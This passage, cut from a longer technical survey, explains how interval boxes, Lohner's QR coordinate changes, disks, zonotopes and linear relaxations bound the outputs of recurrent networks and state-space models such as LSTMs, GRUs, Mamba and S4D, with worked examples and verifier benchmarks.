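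These rates explain the early saturation. When one token could vary by 10⁻¹⁰, its effect on the box for h reached half the maximum after 25 to 44 tokens. The second layer of the GRUs would have needed about 135 tokens at its own interval rate, but it took only 25 to 27 because the boxes it received from the first layer widened rapidly. For these two-layer models, the explanation is based on measurements, since the theorems about growth in gated cells cover only one layer.

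Xie and Alanwar also measured the largest change to one token that IBP could certify at different distances back in the sequence. In the gated models, this limit fell to about a ten-thousandth or less of its initial size within 16 steps, and IBP certified nothing from 128 steps on. Between the nearest token and one 1,024 steps back, the limit grew by a factor of 10 to 18 in Mamba and 24 to 58 in S4D, because distant tokens affect the prediction less. In gated cells, zonotopes and linear relaxations, which keep some relations between coordinates, can certify changes to tokens further back than boxes can.

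The certificates from this last test assume exact arithmetic. If every operation rounded its bounds outward to cover rounding errors, the gated models would lose all their certificates, because the boxes amplify the tiny errors from more than a thousand unperturbed tokens.

Standard IBP training against synonym changes did not help the gated models either. Every trained LSTM and GRU predicted the same class for all reviews. The training recipe may be partly responsible, since Mamba averaged only 62% accuracy after the same training.

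All these measurements come from one preprint and small models without pretraining. The flat profiles in particular may not carry over to Mamba language models, which have dozens of layers, because the theory allows the loss to grow with distance when layers are stacked.

### Other bounds for state-space models

In August 2025, *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models* still described formal verification of state space models as "largely unexplored". Several groups have since derived bounds that do not require propagating a box through every step.

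Humphries and Midgley (2026), in *A Log-Timescale Perturbation Bound for Selective State Space Models*, limit how far two runs of one Mamba coordinate can drift apart. They use a version of the update in which the new state is a weighted average of the old state and a target c:

h′ = ah + (1 − a)c.

Suppose that at every step the timescales of the two runs differ by at most a factor e^ρ and their targets by at most η, and that one run's targets and starting state lie between −m and m. A change in the timescale also changes the weight a, but by no more than (e^ρ − 1)(1 − a). The gap between the runs therefore satisfies

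new gap ≤ a · old gap + (1 − a) · E, where E = η + 2m(e^ρ − 1).

The right-hand side is a weighted average of the old gap and E, so the gap between two runs that start together never exceeds E, however long the sequence. With m = 1, η = 0 and ρ = 0.1, E is about 0.21. Humphries and Midgley construct runs whose gap comes arbitrarily close to 0.10, so no bound that uses only m, η and ρ could be much more than twice as tight. If the timescales can differ by a factor of 2 or more, the result is no tighter than the bound that follows from both states being bounded.

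An earlier bound by Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) measures the change in the timescale as a difference instead of a ratio. This bound grows in proportion to the sequence length unless the timescale has a positive lower limit. In one trained model, Humphries and Midgley could certify a lower limit of only about 10⁻²¹, which is far too small to stop that growth at any length they tested.

Their own bound has the same weakness as the boxes of Xie and Alanwar, because its constants are large. They trained two-block models on one day of data from a limit order book, the running list of buy and sell offers on an exchange, and used interval arithmetic to compute the ranges for the targets and timescales. The resulting bounds on each block's output were more than 100,000 times larger than any change gradient attacks found. Loose bounds may not explain the whole gap, since attacks can miss the worst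 case and the bounds cover every possible input to a block, not just those near a given sequence.

Another approach is to build a limit into the network. *LipSSM* (Yoshino, Uchida and colleagues, 2026) designs stacks of state-space layers that satisfy a Lipschitz bound, a cap on how much the output can change per unit of change in the input. Capping each layer separately usually gives a loose cap for the whole stack and restricts what the network can learn, so the design passes information between consecutive layers to obtain a tighter cap for the whole stack.

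## Changing coordinates at every step

In the rotating example, W turns a square by 45 degrees, and the box rule draws a larger upright square around it. Rudolf Lohner countered this enlargement in his 1988 doctoral thesis on differential equations by letting the square turn with the state. His method keeps a box in tilted coordinates and chooses new coordinates at every step. Zhang and Yap (2026) note in *A Novel Approach to the Initial Value Problem* that experts still regard his method as the best technique against wrapping.

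### The algorithm

Take the linear update h′ = Wh + u, where u may lie anywhere in a box with centre m and radius s. The method describes the possible states by a centre c, a matrix Q and a radius r, which together stand for all points

c + Qv with |vᵢ| ≤ rᵢ for each coordinate i.

The columns of Q give the directions of the set's edges. At the start Q is the identity matrix, so the set is an ordinary box. Neher, Jackson and Nedialkov (2005), in *On Taylor model based integration of ODEs*, set out the steps for linear differential equations. In the present notation, one update goes as follows:

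1. Compute A = WQ. The old set moves to the points Wc + Av, with no loss.
2. If the user wants a box for h′, return the one with centre Wc + m and radius |A|r + s.
3. Choose an invertible matrix Q′ for the new coordinates.
4. Set the new centre to c′ = Wc + m.
5. Set the new radius to r′ = |Q′⁻¹A|r + |Q′⁻¹|s.

The new state can be written as c′ + Av + w, where w is the deviation of u from its centre. In the new coordinates, the state's deviation from c′ is Q′⁻¹Av + Q′⁻¹w. Applying the box rule to these two terms gives exactly r′, so line 5 is sound. The box in line 2 is only for reading out a result, and the next update starts from c′, Q′ and r′ instead.

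In line 5, the program must multiply Q′⁻¹ by A before taking absolute values, so that positive and negative terms can cancel. Using |Q′⁻¹||A|r instead would bring back the wrapping.

The methods differ in how they choose Q′. The parallelepiped method takes Q′ = A, the edges of the moved set. Then Q′⁻¹A is the identity and r′ = r + |A⁻¹|s, so only the new error needs wrapping. Lohner's QR method factors A into Q′R, where Q′ is orthogonal (its columns are perpendicular and have length 1) and R is upper triangular (all entries below its diagonal are zero). The inverse of an orthogonal matrix is its transpose Q′ᵀ, so the radius update becomes

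r′ = |R|r + |Q′ᵀ|s.

### The rotating example again

W is a rotation times 0.6√2, or about 0.85, so the orthogonal factor contains the whole rotation and R is 0.85 times the identity, up to signs. The input has radius 0.5ε in each coordinate, and |Q′ᵀ|s is 0.5ε or 0.71ε in each coordinate, depending on how far the coordinates have turned. Each step multiplies the radii by 0.85 and adds at most 0.71ε, so they never exceed 0.71ε/(1 − 0.85), about 4.7ε.

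The table compares the boxes for h that the two methods return. Both coordinates have the same radius.

| Steps | Plain boxes | QR method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50ε | 0.50ε |
| 2 | 1.10ε | 1.10ε |
| 3 | 1.82ε | 1.82ε |
| 5 | 3.72ε | 2.77ε |
| 10 | 13.0ε | 3.17ε |
| 50 | about 23,000ε | 3.93ε |
| 51 | about 27,000ε | 5.21ε |

After many steps, the QR radius alternates between 3.93ε and 5.21ε. The smaller value is the tightest possible if the two input coordinates vary independently. The larger value occurs when the old square has just turned onto its corner, which makes the upright box around it wider. This widening does not accumulate, because the upright box is never used in the next update.

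The parallelepiped method produces the same sets in this example, since W stretches all directions equally. It fails when W does not.

### Why the edges should stay perpendicular

The matrix W with rows (0.7, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.7) multiplies the direction (1, 1) by 0.9 and the direction (1, −1) by 0.5. After ten steps of the parallelepiped method, the edges of the set are the columns of W¹⁰. Both have turned towards (1, 1), because that direction shrinks more slowly, and they are now only a third of a degree apart. The parallelogram they form is so thin that, to contain a new square error of radius s, it must extend 357s from its centre in each coordinate. Each further step multiplies that factor by 1.8.

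A matrix with nearly parallel columns is ill-conditioned, meaning its inverse greatly magnifies some small changes. This makes the term |A⁻¹|s in the radius update huge. Neher and colleagues note that the method works well only when all eigenvalues have the same magnitude, and they regard breakdown as the normal outcome.

The QR method replaces the sliver with a rectangle, which fits the old set slightly less tightly but keeps the inverse from greatly widening the bounds. In the example, the rectangle's axes settle along (1, 1) and (1, −1). The radii in these directions follow r₁′ = 0.9r₁ + 1.41s and r₂′ = 0.5r₂ + 1.41s, so they approach 14.1s and 2.8s. The upright box that the method returns has radius 11s. Plain boxes would give a slightly smaller radius, 10s, because W has no negative entries. Changing coordinates can therefore loosen the bounds where boxes were already tight.

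The order of the columns also affects the size of the new rectangle. A QR factorisation keeps the direction of the first column and makes the others perpendicular to it. Suppose the moved set has a long edge (10, 10) and a short edge (1, 0), measured from its centre. If the short edge comes first, the new rectangle is upright, with radii 11 and 10 and an area of 440. If the long edge comes first, the radii are 14.8 and 0.71 and the area is 42, close to the parallelogram's own 40. Lohner therefore sorts the columns by edge length, longest first, before factoring, which is called column pivoting. The edge lengths depend on r as well as A, so a long column can give a short edge if its coordinate has a tiny radius.

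### Wrapping as numerical instability

Geometry explains single steps well but helps little with hundreds of them. Nedialkov and Jackson (2001), in *Some Recent Advances in Validated Methods for IVP's for ODE's*, treat the radius update as a numerical method and study whether it is stable. Plain boxes multiply old errors by |W| at each step, while the QR method multiplies them by |R|. In this view, wrapping is an instability of the method, because the computed errors grow even though the system damps them.

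The eigenvalues of a triangular matrix such as R are its diagonal entries. Taking absolute values entrywise preserves their magnitudes, so |R| has the same spectral radius as R. The spectral radius of |W|, however, can be much larger than that of W.

When W is the same at every step, the rule WQ = Q′R is simultaneous iteration, a standard procedure for computing eigenvalues. If the eigenvalues are nonzero and have distinct magnitudes, the diagonal of R approaches those magnitudes. Nedialkov and Jackson conclude that the spectral radius of |R| approaches that of W. The bound on the accumulated error is then not much larger than the bound for an ordinary numerical method without guarantees.

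Pairs of complex eigenvalues, which make the state rotate, are harder to analyse. If such a pair dominates, R keeps changing and the spectral radius of |R| can exceed that of W. In the paper's examples, the error still stayed close to that of the ordinary method.

Even when the spectral radius of |R| is below 1, large entries above the diagonal of R can make the radii grow for many steps before they level off.

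### A comparison on affine iterations

Revol compared several methods on updates with a fixed matrix A and a box for the constant term. The matrices had 10 or 100 rows. Each had a spectral radius below 1, but replacing its entries with their absolute values gave a matrix with a spectral radius above 1. Some matrices were close to singular or had entries of very different sizes. The table gives the run times for matrices with neither problem.

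| Method | Time, 10 coordinates | Time, 100 coordinates | Long-run behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain boxes | 0.009 s | 0.016 s | Diverged |
| One fixed rotation from a singular value decomposition | 0.016 s | 0.043 s | Diverged |
| Lohner's QR method | 0.017 s | 0.061 s | Diverged |
| k steps combined into one | 0.004 s | 0.005 s | Converged |
| Affine arithmetic | 8.2 s | 70.9 s | Converged with 10 coordinates, eventually diverged with 100 |

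Affine arithmetic, which records how each coordinate depends on shared variables, gave good bounds but was at least a hundred times slower than any other method. Combining k steps was fast and accurate, but it works only when the update is linear.

Changing once to fixed orthogonal coordinates takes less computation than Lohner's repeated factorisation, but Revol found that in theory it does not improve the worst-case bound. In practice, the rotation from the singular value decomposition helped in the first iterations when the entries of A had very different sizes. Revol recommends rescaling A and then running plain boxes and Lohner's method side by side.

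Lohner's method diverged in these tests, which is surprising given the analysis by Nedialkov and Jackson. In all the tests, widths grew rapidly after about 30 to 50 steps. Revol used no column pivoting, which may have contributed.

The formula Revol prints for Lohner's method may be a more important cause of the divergence. It gets each new orthogonal matrix by factorising RQ, but that matrix is only the latest change of coordinates, and Lohner's method uses the product of all the changes so far. If the eigenvalues have distinct magnitudes, the successive changes approach the identity up to signs, and the printed update goes back to using plain boxes. If Revol's program followed this formula, its divergence is not evidence against Lohner's method.

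### Updates with an activation function

For a nonlinear update h′ = f(h), Lohner uses the mean-value form. For any state h in the current set,

f(h) = f(c) + J(h − c),

where each row of J contains derivatives of f at some point between c and h. The program does not know these points, so it computes an interval for every entry of J that covers the whole set. It takes the midpoints of these intervals as the matrix W for the step and uses them to choose Q′. In the radius update, it multiplies Q′⁻¹ by the full interval matrix JQ, so the uncertainty in the derivatives also enters the bound.

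When the set is narrow, the slope of tanh varies little over it. In the previous section's network, which applies tanh after the rotating matrix, plain boxes saturate at a radius of about two thirds when ε = 0.01. With the QR method, the inputs to tanh stay below 0.07 in absolute value, where its slope is between 0.995 and 1. Each step then multiplies the radii by at most 0.853 instead of 0.849, and the bounds on h also stay below 0.07. For larger ε, the range of slopes widens and the QR method's advantage shrinks.

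The mean-value form also helps in gated cells, because effects of opposite sign can cancel in J. For narrow sets, this avoids most of the loss of precision within a step that can make boxes expand in LSTMs and GRUs.

ReLU is harder to handle because its slope jumps from 0 to 1. If a neuron's input can have either sign, its slope can take any value in that range, however narrow the set is. So if a neuron is exactly at its threshold, shrinking ε does not remove the uncertainty about whether it is active.

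### Doubletons in neural networks

Lohner's method has a refinement that keeps the original uncertainty apart from later errors. A doubleton is a set of the form

x + Cr + Qq,

where x is a centre, C and Q are matrices, and r and q may lie anywhere in two separate boxes. The first box is the original input box, and the program never encloses it again. An affine layer with matrix L simply changes C to LC. The second box contains errors from nonlinear operations and rounding, and only this part needs new coordinates. In tests on differential equations, *Algorithm for rigorous integration of Delay Differential Equations* describes this as the most efficient of Lohner's representations; the paper (2016) also computes the QR factorisation in ordinary floating point, so Q is only close to orthogonal.

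A recurrent network with perturbed inputs gains less from this separation, because new uncertainty arrives at every step. *A Lohner-type algorithm for control systems and ordinary differential inclusions* (2007) covers differential equations with uncertain inputs, which are analogous. Its algorithm moves the centre of each new uncertainty into x and adds the remainder to q, as it does with other errors. An equilibrium layer has only one perturbed input, whose linear effect could stay in C through every update.

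Krukowski and colleagues adapted doubletons to feedforward networks, in which successive layers can have different widths. If a layer has the same width as the last and LQ is invertible, they can use LQ itself as the new Q, as in the parallelepiped method. Otherwise they use a QR factorisation. They factor all of LQ if the new layer is at least as wide as the old one, but only the leading d × d block if the new layer is narrower, with d neurons. Another variant sorts the columns before factoring, taking into account the widths of the error intervals.

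An activation function needs a linear approximation and a bound on the error. The slope of the approximation changes C and Q, and the error goes into q. Krukowski and colleagues give a rule for ReLU in affine arithmetic. If a neuron's input v lies between −1 and 1, their rule encloses ReLU(v) in 0.25v + 0.375 ± 0.375. The term 0.25v preserves part of the relation to the network's input, while ±0.375 introduces a new independent error. The resulting range is [−0.25, 1], compared with a true range of [0, 1]. A slope of 0.5 would reduce the error to ±0.25 but widen the range to [−0.5, 1].

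They tested the methods on images of digits and on small colour photographs, using convolutional networks of three sizes and a fully connected network with four hidden layers of 100 neurons. Many of the test inputs lay near a decision boundary. For each input, they measured the widest interval among the class probabilities and compared it with the spread of the outputs for 1,000 random allowed inputs. Any sound bound must be at least as wide as that spread, but the true range may be wider because random samples can miss the extremes.

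Doubletons and affine arithmetic gave nearly identical bounds, and both were much tighter than IBP. Even at moderate perturbations, IBP often returned an interval of width 1 for a probability, which carries no information. On the medium and large convolutional networks for handwritten digits, affine arithmetic stayed close to the sampled spread, especially after IBP training. The gap between the methods narrowed as the perturbations used in training grew, because training had adapted the networks to the boxes. The results appear as curves on a logarithmic scale, without exact figures.

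Doubletons required far more computation, which grows with the cube of the widest layer's width because the method multiplies and factors full matrices even when the layer is sparse, as a convolution is. On large networks, affine arithmetic was faster by orders of magnitude. Doubletons took too long even for the small convolutional network on colour images, so Krukowski and colleagues recommend affine arithmetic. They give no table of run times. Their program accounts for rounding errors, which most neural network verifiers ignore.

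A recurrent network would need a new factorisation at every token. With 1,024 state coordinates, one dense matrix product takes about a billion multiplications, compared with a million for the box rule. Some of the success on differential equations may also not carry over, because a recurrent update can change the state completely. Krukowski and colleagues point out that a short time step in a differential equation barely changes the state, so the coordinates need to change only slightly.

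Most of the evidence from trained recurrent networks is about other kinds of sets, such as the hybrid zonotopes in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026). The case for using Lohner's method on these networks therefore rests on the linear theory, small examples and experience with differential equations.

### One disk for each rotating pair

Some state-space models, including the original complex version of S4D, need no factorisation because their coordinates already separate the rotations. Each state coordinate, or mode, is a complex number that follows

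h′ = λh + bx,

where λ and b are fixed complex numbers and x is a real input. Multiplying by λ turns the point h around 0 and scales its distance from 0 by |λ|. A box for the real and imaginary parts wraps under this rotation, whereas a disk simply becomes another disk, without any loss.

If h lies in a disk of radius ρ and x can vary by up to e, the new disk has radius

ρ′ = |λ|ρ + |b|e.

When |λ| is below 1 and e stays bounded, the radius also stays bounded. In the rotating example it approaches 4.7ε. The only loss of precision comes from the input, which moves h along a line segment that the method replaces with a disk.

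Xie and Alanwar prove that this loss never exceeds a factor of π/2, about 1.57, however long the sequence. Relative to its centre, the reachable set is a sum of line segments, one for each past input, and the disk's radius is the sum of their half-lengths. A segment of half-length ℓ adds ℓ|cos φ| to the set's reach in a direction at angle φ to the segment, which averages 2ℓ/π over all directions. The average reach of the whole set is therefore 2/π times the disk's radius, and the set must reach at least that far in some direction. In the rotating example, the loss factor is 1 after the first step, 1.43 after four steps and 1.37 after five.

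The factor compares the disk with the point of the reachable set farthest from the centre. The bound on a particular output can be looser by much more than this factor. Suppose a single input moves the state only along the imaginary axis and the output depends only on the real part. The output cannot change, and a box gives it a range of zero width, but a disk of radius ε allows it to vary by ε in either direction.

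The two trained models from the film-review test are complex-diagonal layers of this kind. Xie and Alanwar predicted before the test that boxes would wrap and disks would not, and they were right for both models. The boxes were already enormously loose with no text before the review, while the disks' looseness factor stayed at 5,200 to 6,200 as the context grew, even in the limit of infinite length. In that limit the disks certified 89% of the reviews for one model and 93.5% for the other at ε = 10⁻⁸, while the boxes gave no finite bound. Some of the remaining looseness comes from sources other than the disks, since even the real-valued S4D models, whose state updates add none, had factors of several hundred.

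Disks lose their constant guarantee when λ is uncertain, for instance because the layer computes it from a perturbed input. In an example from Xie and Alanwar, the state starts anywhere in the disk of radius 1 around the point 1, and each later step either leaves it in place or rotates it about 0 by an angle ϑ. The disk of radius 2 around 0 always contains the true states. But at every step the method must enclose both the old disk and its rotated copy in a new disk, whose radius grows towards 1 + cot(ϑ/4).

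| Angle ϑ | Limit of the computed radius | Limit of the loss factor |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| 10° | 24 | 12 |
| 1° | 230 | 115 |

A smaller uncertainty in the angle eventually leads to a larger loss, but the loss takes more steps to build up. Shrinking the state by a known factor at every step does not help, because it shrinks the computed and true radii by the same factor. Xie and Alanwar leave open whether another kind of set could follow such layers over sequences of any length.

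## Tracking relations between neurons across time steps

Lohner's method rotates the box along with the state, but it still encloses the state in a new box at every step. Many verifiers for recurrent networks instead record how each neuron depends on earlier neurons, and through them on the inputs. They keep these relations linear, so effects that reach a neuron by different routes can cancel. The resulting bounds are much tighter on short sequences, but longer sequences take more computation and usually give looser bounds.

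### Unrolling the network

Unrolling rewrites a recurrent network that reads T inputs as an equivalent feedforward network with T layers that share their weights, where each layer also receives one of the inputs. Methods for feedforward networks can then be applied, but each certificate covers only the chosen T. The next section describes invariants that avoid this limit.

The verifier encloses each activation function between two straight lines. If the input v of a ReLU neuron lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then

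uv/(u − l) ≤ ReLU(v) ≤ u(v − l)/(u − l).

For v between −1 and 1, the lower and upper lines are 0.5v and 0.5v + 0.5. If v cannot change sign, ReLU is a straight line over the range, so the verifier loses no precision.

Now suppose a logit is a weighted sum of the coordinates of h₂, the state after two steps. The verifier finds an upper limit for it by working backwards:

1. Replace each coordinate of h₂ with its upper line if its weight is positive and with its lower line if its weight is negative. This gives a linear function of Wh₁ + Ux₂ + b.
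2. Collect the terms in h₁. Each coordinate of h₁ now has a single weight, in which positive and negative routes have already cancelled.
3. Replace each coordinate of h₁ with the line that its new weight calls for, which leaves a linear function of x₁ and x₂.
4. Evaluate this function at the centre of the input box and add ε times the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients.

Absolute values appear only in the last step. For a linear update, the weights in step 2 come from powers of W, so the radius is the tightest possible after any number of updates, with no wrapping.

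With an activation function, the gap between the upper and lower lines adds error at each step. In the network that applies tanh after the rotating matrix, if |v| is at most R, then tanh(v) differs from v by at most R − tanh(R), so two lines of slope 1 enclose it. At ε = 0.01, the linear part of the bound never exceeds 0.0304, and the errors from all earlier steps add less than 0.0001 in total, however long the sequence. Bounds from plain boxes level off at about two thirds. But once ε exceeds about 0.087, the bound from the slope-1 lines grows without limit, because wider ranges loosen the lines and looser lines widen the next range. Flatter lines can prevent this divergence, but they preserve less of the relation to the inputs.

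The verifier needs the range of every neuron's input before it can draw its lines. The approach that gives the tightest ranges runs a separate backward pass for each step, so T steps need about T²/2 single-step substitutions, or about half a million for 1,024 tokens.

### One LSTM product between two planes

The hidden state of an LSTM is a product, h = σ(x)·tanh(y), where σ is now the sigmoid, x is the input of the output gate and y is the cell state. Because the product depends on two variables, the verifier needs planes instead of lines. If x and y both lie between −1 and 1, one valid pair is

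−0.16x + 0.22y − 0.18 ≤ σ(x)·tanh(y) ≤ 0.16x + 0.22y + 0.18.

At x = y = 1, the product is 0.557 and the upper plane is at 0.56. At x = y = −1, the product is −0.205 and the upper plane is at −0.20. The upper plane is closest to the surface near x = 0.85 on the edge y = 1, where it is 0.002 above the surface. The upper and lower planes are 0.36 apart on average, but only 0.04 apart where x = −1 and the gate is nearly closed. A box would allow any value between −0.557 and 0.557, a range of 1.11, and would not relate the product to x or y.

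Ryou, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, find such planes in two stages. They first compute the product at 100 random points and solve a small linear program for the plane that stays below all of them with the least total gap. This plane may still rise above the surface between the sampled points, so they calculate the largest violation exactly and lower the plane by that amount. The largest violation can occur only at a corner, at certain points on the edges or at an interior point where both partial derivatives are zero. They find the edge and interior points by solving polynomial equations. They construct an upper plane the same way, with the directions reversed.

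Soundness depends on this correction. The paper's introductory example gives the lower plane 0.04x + 0.46y + 0.01, which would fail the check because it is positive at x = 1 and y = 0, where the product is 0. This error in the example does not necessarily affect the program.

An LSTM step also multiplies the forget gate by the old cell state and the input gate by the candidate. Once planes bound all three products from above and below, the backward pass works as before.

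### POPQORN, Cert-RNN and Prover

In *POPQORN*, Ko, Lyu and colleagues (2019) presented the first guaranteed robustness bounds for LSTMs and GRUs. Their program finds each plane by gradient descent. They cut images of handwritten digits into 4, 7 or 14 pieces, fed the pieces to the network one after another and allowed every pixel to change. The table gives average results for 32-unit LSTMs, with a separate network for each number of pieces.

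| Steps | Certified radius | Smallest change found by an attack | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0202 | 0.2546 | 13 |
| 7 | 0.0165 | 0.2635 | 16 |
| 14 | 0.0099 | 0.3148 | 32 |

The true limit lies between the certified radius and the attack's result, and the gap between them more than doubles from 4 to 14 steps. On a server with 16 graphics processors, 1,000 images took about four hours at 4 steps and a day at 14.

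In *Cert-RNN*, Du, Ji and colleagues (2021) replaced gradient descent with explicit formulas for the planes and carried zonotopes forward through the network. On digits recorded as pen strokes, they certified an average radius 1.86 times as large as POPQORN's for a plain recurrent network. For an LSTM, the average running time fell from 46.78 to 2.66 minutes. They attribute the tighter bounds to zonotopes, which preserve relations between variables that they say POPQORN's interval arithmetic loses. This overstates the difference, since POPQORN also carries linear relations back to the inputs.

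Prover, the verifier by Ryou and colleagues, computes planes faster and also adapts them to the property it has to prove. For each product, it prepares five valid lower planes and five valid upper planes. Any weighted average of valid lower planes is also a valid lower plane, so Prover can use gradient descent to adjust the weights and raise the final lower bound on the correct class's lead. It also bounds the difference between two logits directly, so changes that affect both equally cancel, whereas POPQORN bounds each logit separately.

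On ten digit images cut into seven pieces, POPQORN took 2,160 seconds per image to find the largest certifiable change to the first piece. Prover took 65 seconds with single planes and 348 with weighted averages, and certified larger changes in both cases. The averages matter most in deep networks. With changes of up to 0.01 to every pixel and four steps, single planes certified 89% of images for a one-layer LSTM but only 65% for three layers. Averages raised these shares to 91% and 95%. Even with averages, the certified share for the one-layer network fell from 91% at four steps to 63% at seven.

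Prover was also the first verifier to certify speech classifiers. On a task with 35 spoken words, it certified 46% of the correctly classified recordings against changes of −100 decibels, or at most one hundred-thousandth of the recording's peak amplitude. This is less than one level of ordinary 16-bit audio. *STR-Cert* (2024) used Prover's planes to certify networks that read text in images.

Both POPQORN and Prover certified larger changes to late inputs than to early ones. Ko and colleagues saw this in pen strokes and suggested that early points influence more of the digit's shape. Ryou and colleagues saw the same pattern in image pieces, but their explanation is that errors from an early piece pass through more steps. A small certified radius at one position therefore does not show that the network is sensitive there.

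### Limiting the number of symbols

A zonotope describes a state as a centre plus e₁g₁ + e₂g₂ + …, where each gᵢ is a fixed vector, called a generator, and each symbol eᵢ can take any value between −1 and 1. Coordinates that share a symbol move together. An affine layer multiplies the centre and every generator by its matrix, without approximation error. According to the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), activation functions can add new generators, which represent the approximation error.

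In a recurrent network, these symbols accumulate across time steps. An LSTM with 64 units has three products per unit, so one new symbol per product adds 192 symbols at every step and nearly 200,000 over 1,024 steps. Each step must update all the symbols so far, so the total computation grows with the square of the sequence length.

Symbol reduction limits this work by keeping a fixed number of symbols and enclosing the rest in a box. Suppose the generators are (3, 3), (0.2, −0.1), (0.1, 0.1) and (0, 0.1). The program keeps (3, 3) and sums the absolute values of the other three in each coordinate. This gives a box with radius 0.3 in both directions, which needs only the two generators (0.3, 0) and (0, 0.3). The set grows slightly but stays long and thin. Boxing (3, 3) as well would turn it into a large square.

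Reduction brings back some wrapping, but only in the part that the program boxes. If the budget is no larger than the number of coordinates, every step ends in a plain box. With a larger budget, the program keeps symbols for several steps before boxing them, and their effects can shrink or cancel in the meantime. This also works with an activation function after every step, unlike combining several steps into one matrix.

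### How far back a certificate can reach

Xie and Alanwar also ran their single-token perturbation test with methods that track relations. They placed 1,024 tokens of neutral text before each film review, perturbed one token at distance d from the end and measured the certified radius, the largest ε at which a method could prove that the prediction stays the same.

Boxes certified nothing in LSTMs and GRUs from 128 tokens on, but zonotopes with a budget of 2,048 symbols did much better. On most reviews, they kept at least a tenth of the radius certified at distance 1, up to 128 tokens back for GRUs and 512 for LSTMs. At 1,024 tokens, they still certified a positive radius on every review, but only 14 to 58.5% of LSTM reviews and no GRU reviews kept a tenth of the starting value. Xie and Alanwar had predicted 80%. When they varied the budget for one training run of each model, larger budgets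 reached further back, up to the longest distance tested.

They also tried CROWN, a widely used verifier that works backwards through linear relations, on 20 reviews from each training run. CROWN kept a tenth of its starting radius at 64 tokens on every review, but a single bound took 160 to 181 seconds. CROWN-IBP, a variant that needs less computation, uses boxes to compute the ranges of intermediate neurons and linear relations only for the final output. Neither CROWN-IBP nor boxes alone certified anything on these reviews from 64 tokens on. The failure therefore comes from the intermediate ranges, because linear relations computed over a range that is far too wide are too loose to help.

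### When a box is tighter

A set that records relations can still give a wider interval than a box. Suppose v lies between −r and r. A zonotope represents tanh(v) as a slope times v plus an independent error. If the slope is that of the line connecting the two ends of the curve, the error is only 0.00013 at r = 0.1. At r = 2, the representation is 0.482v ± 0.283, which allows values up to 1.25, while a box gives the correct limit, tanh(2) ≈ 0.96. A slightly steeper line would reduce the error to about 0.20 but allow values up to 1.36.

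Keeping the relation to v helps far more than the slightly wider range hurts when r is small, because the error shrinks with the cube of r, but the extra width can outweigh this benefit when r is large. A flatter line avoids the extra width but loses part of the relation.

Xie and Alanwar found signs of this in the layers where boxes lose nothing over time. On one Mamba model, zonotopes with 256 symbols certified a median radius 110 times that of boxes for the nearest token and 30 times at a distance of 512. On a real-valued S4D model, the advantage fell from 10 times to 1.1 times. Across the three S4D training runs, zonotopes roughly matched or beat boxes at 512 tokens on only 28 to 52.5% of reviews. A zonotope bound at that distance also took 34 to 110 times as long to compute as a box bound. The researchers explain the decline by noting that certified radii grow with distance in these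 models, so the nonlinear errors matter more, but they did not measure those errors separately. A verifier can avoid any loss by running both methods and keeping the better certificate.

Linear relaxations can certify fewer inputs than IBP for a similar reason. On Mamba, S4D and minGRU models trained with IBP, CROWN-IBP certified 9 to 48% of reviews against synonym changes, while plain IBP certified 38.5 to 59%. CROWN-IBP's intermediate boxes were looser because it bounded some operations with a single linear relaxation, where IBP used the exact range.

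### Splitting neurons into cases

When the lines are too loose, a verifier can split the problem into cases. For a ReLU neuron whose input may have either sign, it proves the property once for negative inputs and once for positive ones. ReLU is a straight line in each case, so this neuron adds no error, and the ranges at later steps may shrink as well. But splitting k neurons can produce 2ᵏ cases.

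In *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, Lin and Hong (2026) therefore split only a few neurons. They start from POPQORN's bounds and rank the neurons that can change sign by an estimate of how much each contributes to the correct class's logit. They keep the top five and split the earliest first, because errors from early steps affect all later steps. For tanh and the sigmoid, where no split makes the neuron exact, their most refined version chooses the split point that leaves the smallest area between the new bounding lines.

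Their tests used the first 50 images of each dataset. They raised ε in steps of 0.001 until the original bounds failed, then checked whether splitting could certify the same ε. On colour photographs cut into 8 pieces, with 64 hidden units, splitting certified 32 of 50 images for a ReLU network and 30 for a tanh network. With 32 pieces, those counts were 12 and 4. For small LSTMs that read digits, splitting certified at best 38 of 49 images at two steps, and between 8 and 15 of 50 at seven steps. Each success may mean a gain of only 0.001 in the certified radius, so the counts do not measure how much tighter the bounds became.

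Hybrid zonotopes keep all the cases in one set. Besides the usual symbols, they have binary symbols equal to −1 or 1, and linear equations that link the two kinds. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* uses them to describe ReLU networks exactly. In these closed-loop networks, each output becomes the next input, so only the initial state is uncertain. The method stores the initial state together with the state at step t, so it can find all states reachable from a given set of initial states, as well as all initial states that lead to a given unsafe region.

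The description of the set grows over time, even though the method does not build an unrolled network. Every ReLU whose input can change sign adds four ordinary symbols, one binary symbol and three equations. If the inputs to all ten neurons of a small network could change sign at each of four steps, they would add 40 binary symbols, which allow up to 2⁴⁰ combinations, or about a trillion. To limit this growth, the method can cap the number of binary symbols. It ranks the neurons at all steps by the area of the triangle that encloses ReLU over their input range, treats those with the largest triangles exactly and uses the triangle for the rest. With a high enough cap, the set is exact. In an example network with ten hidden neurons, trained to imitate a simple controlled system, the computed set at step five shrank as the cap rose.

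## Box bounds for sequences of unlimited length

A verifier that unrolls a network proves a result for one sequence length, and a longer sequence needs a new proof. To cover every length at once, the verifier can look for an invariant box, which every allowed update maps into itself. A state that starts in this box never leaves it, so checking one update over the whole box is enough to bound the state at every later step.

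Some recurrent layers have no useful invariant box. For the rotating matrix of the earlier sections, each step multiplies box radii by 1.2 and then adds to them, so no finite box is invariant. LSTMs and GRUs always have a finite invariant box, because their gates and activation functions keep the state bounded, but it can be too wide to certify anything. Xie and Alanwar searched for invariant boxes in their gated film-review models by repeating the interval updates over a passage of text up to 64 times. They found no finite box for the LSTMs. The boxes they found for the GRUs were so wide that, even with no perturbation, the typical lower bound on the winning class's lead was about −15.

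Box bounds work better for Mamba, the minGRU and the real-valued S4D, because each coordinate of their state follows its own update h′ = ah + u, with a between 0 and 1.

### An invariant box for one coordinate

Let a lie anywhere between 0.88 and 0.92 and u anywhere between 0.95 and 1.05, with new values at every step. Suppose h is within r of a centre c. The new state then differs from 0.9c + 1 by

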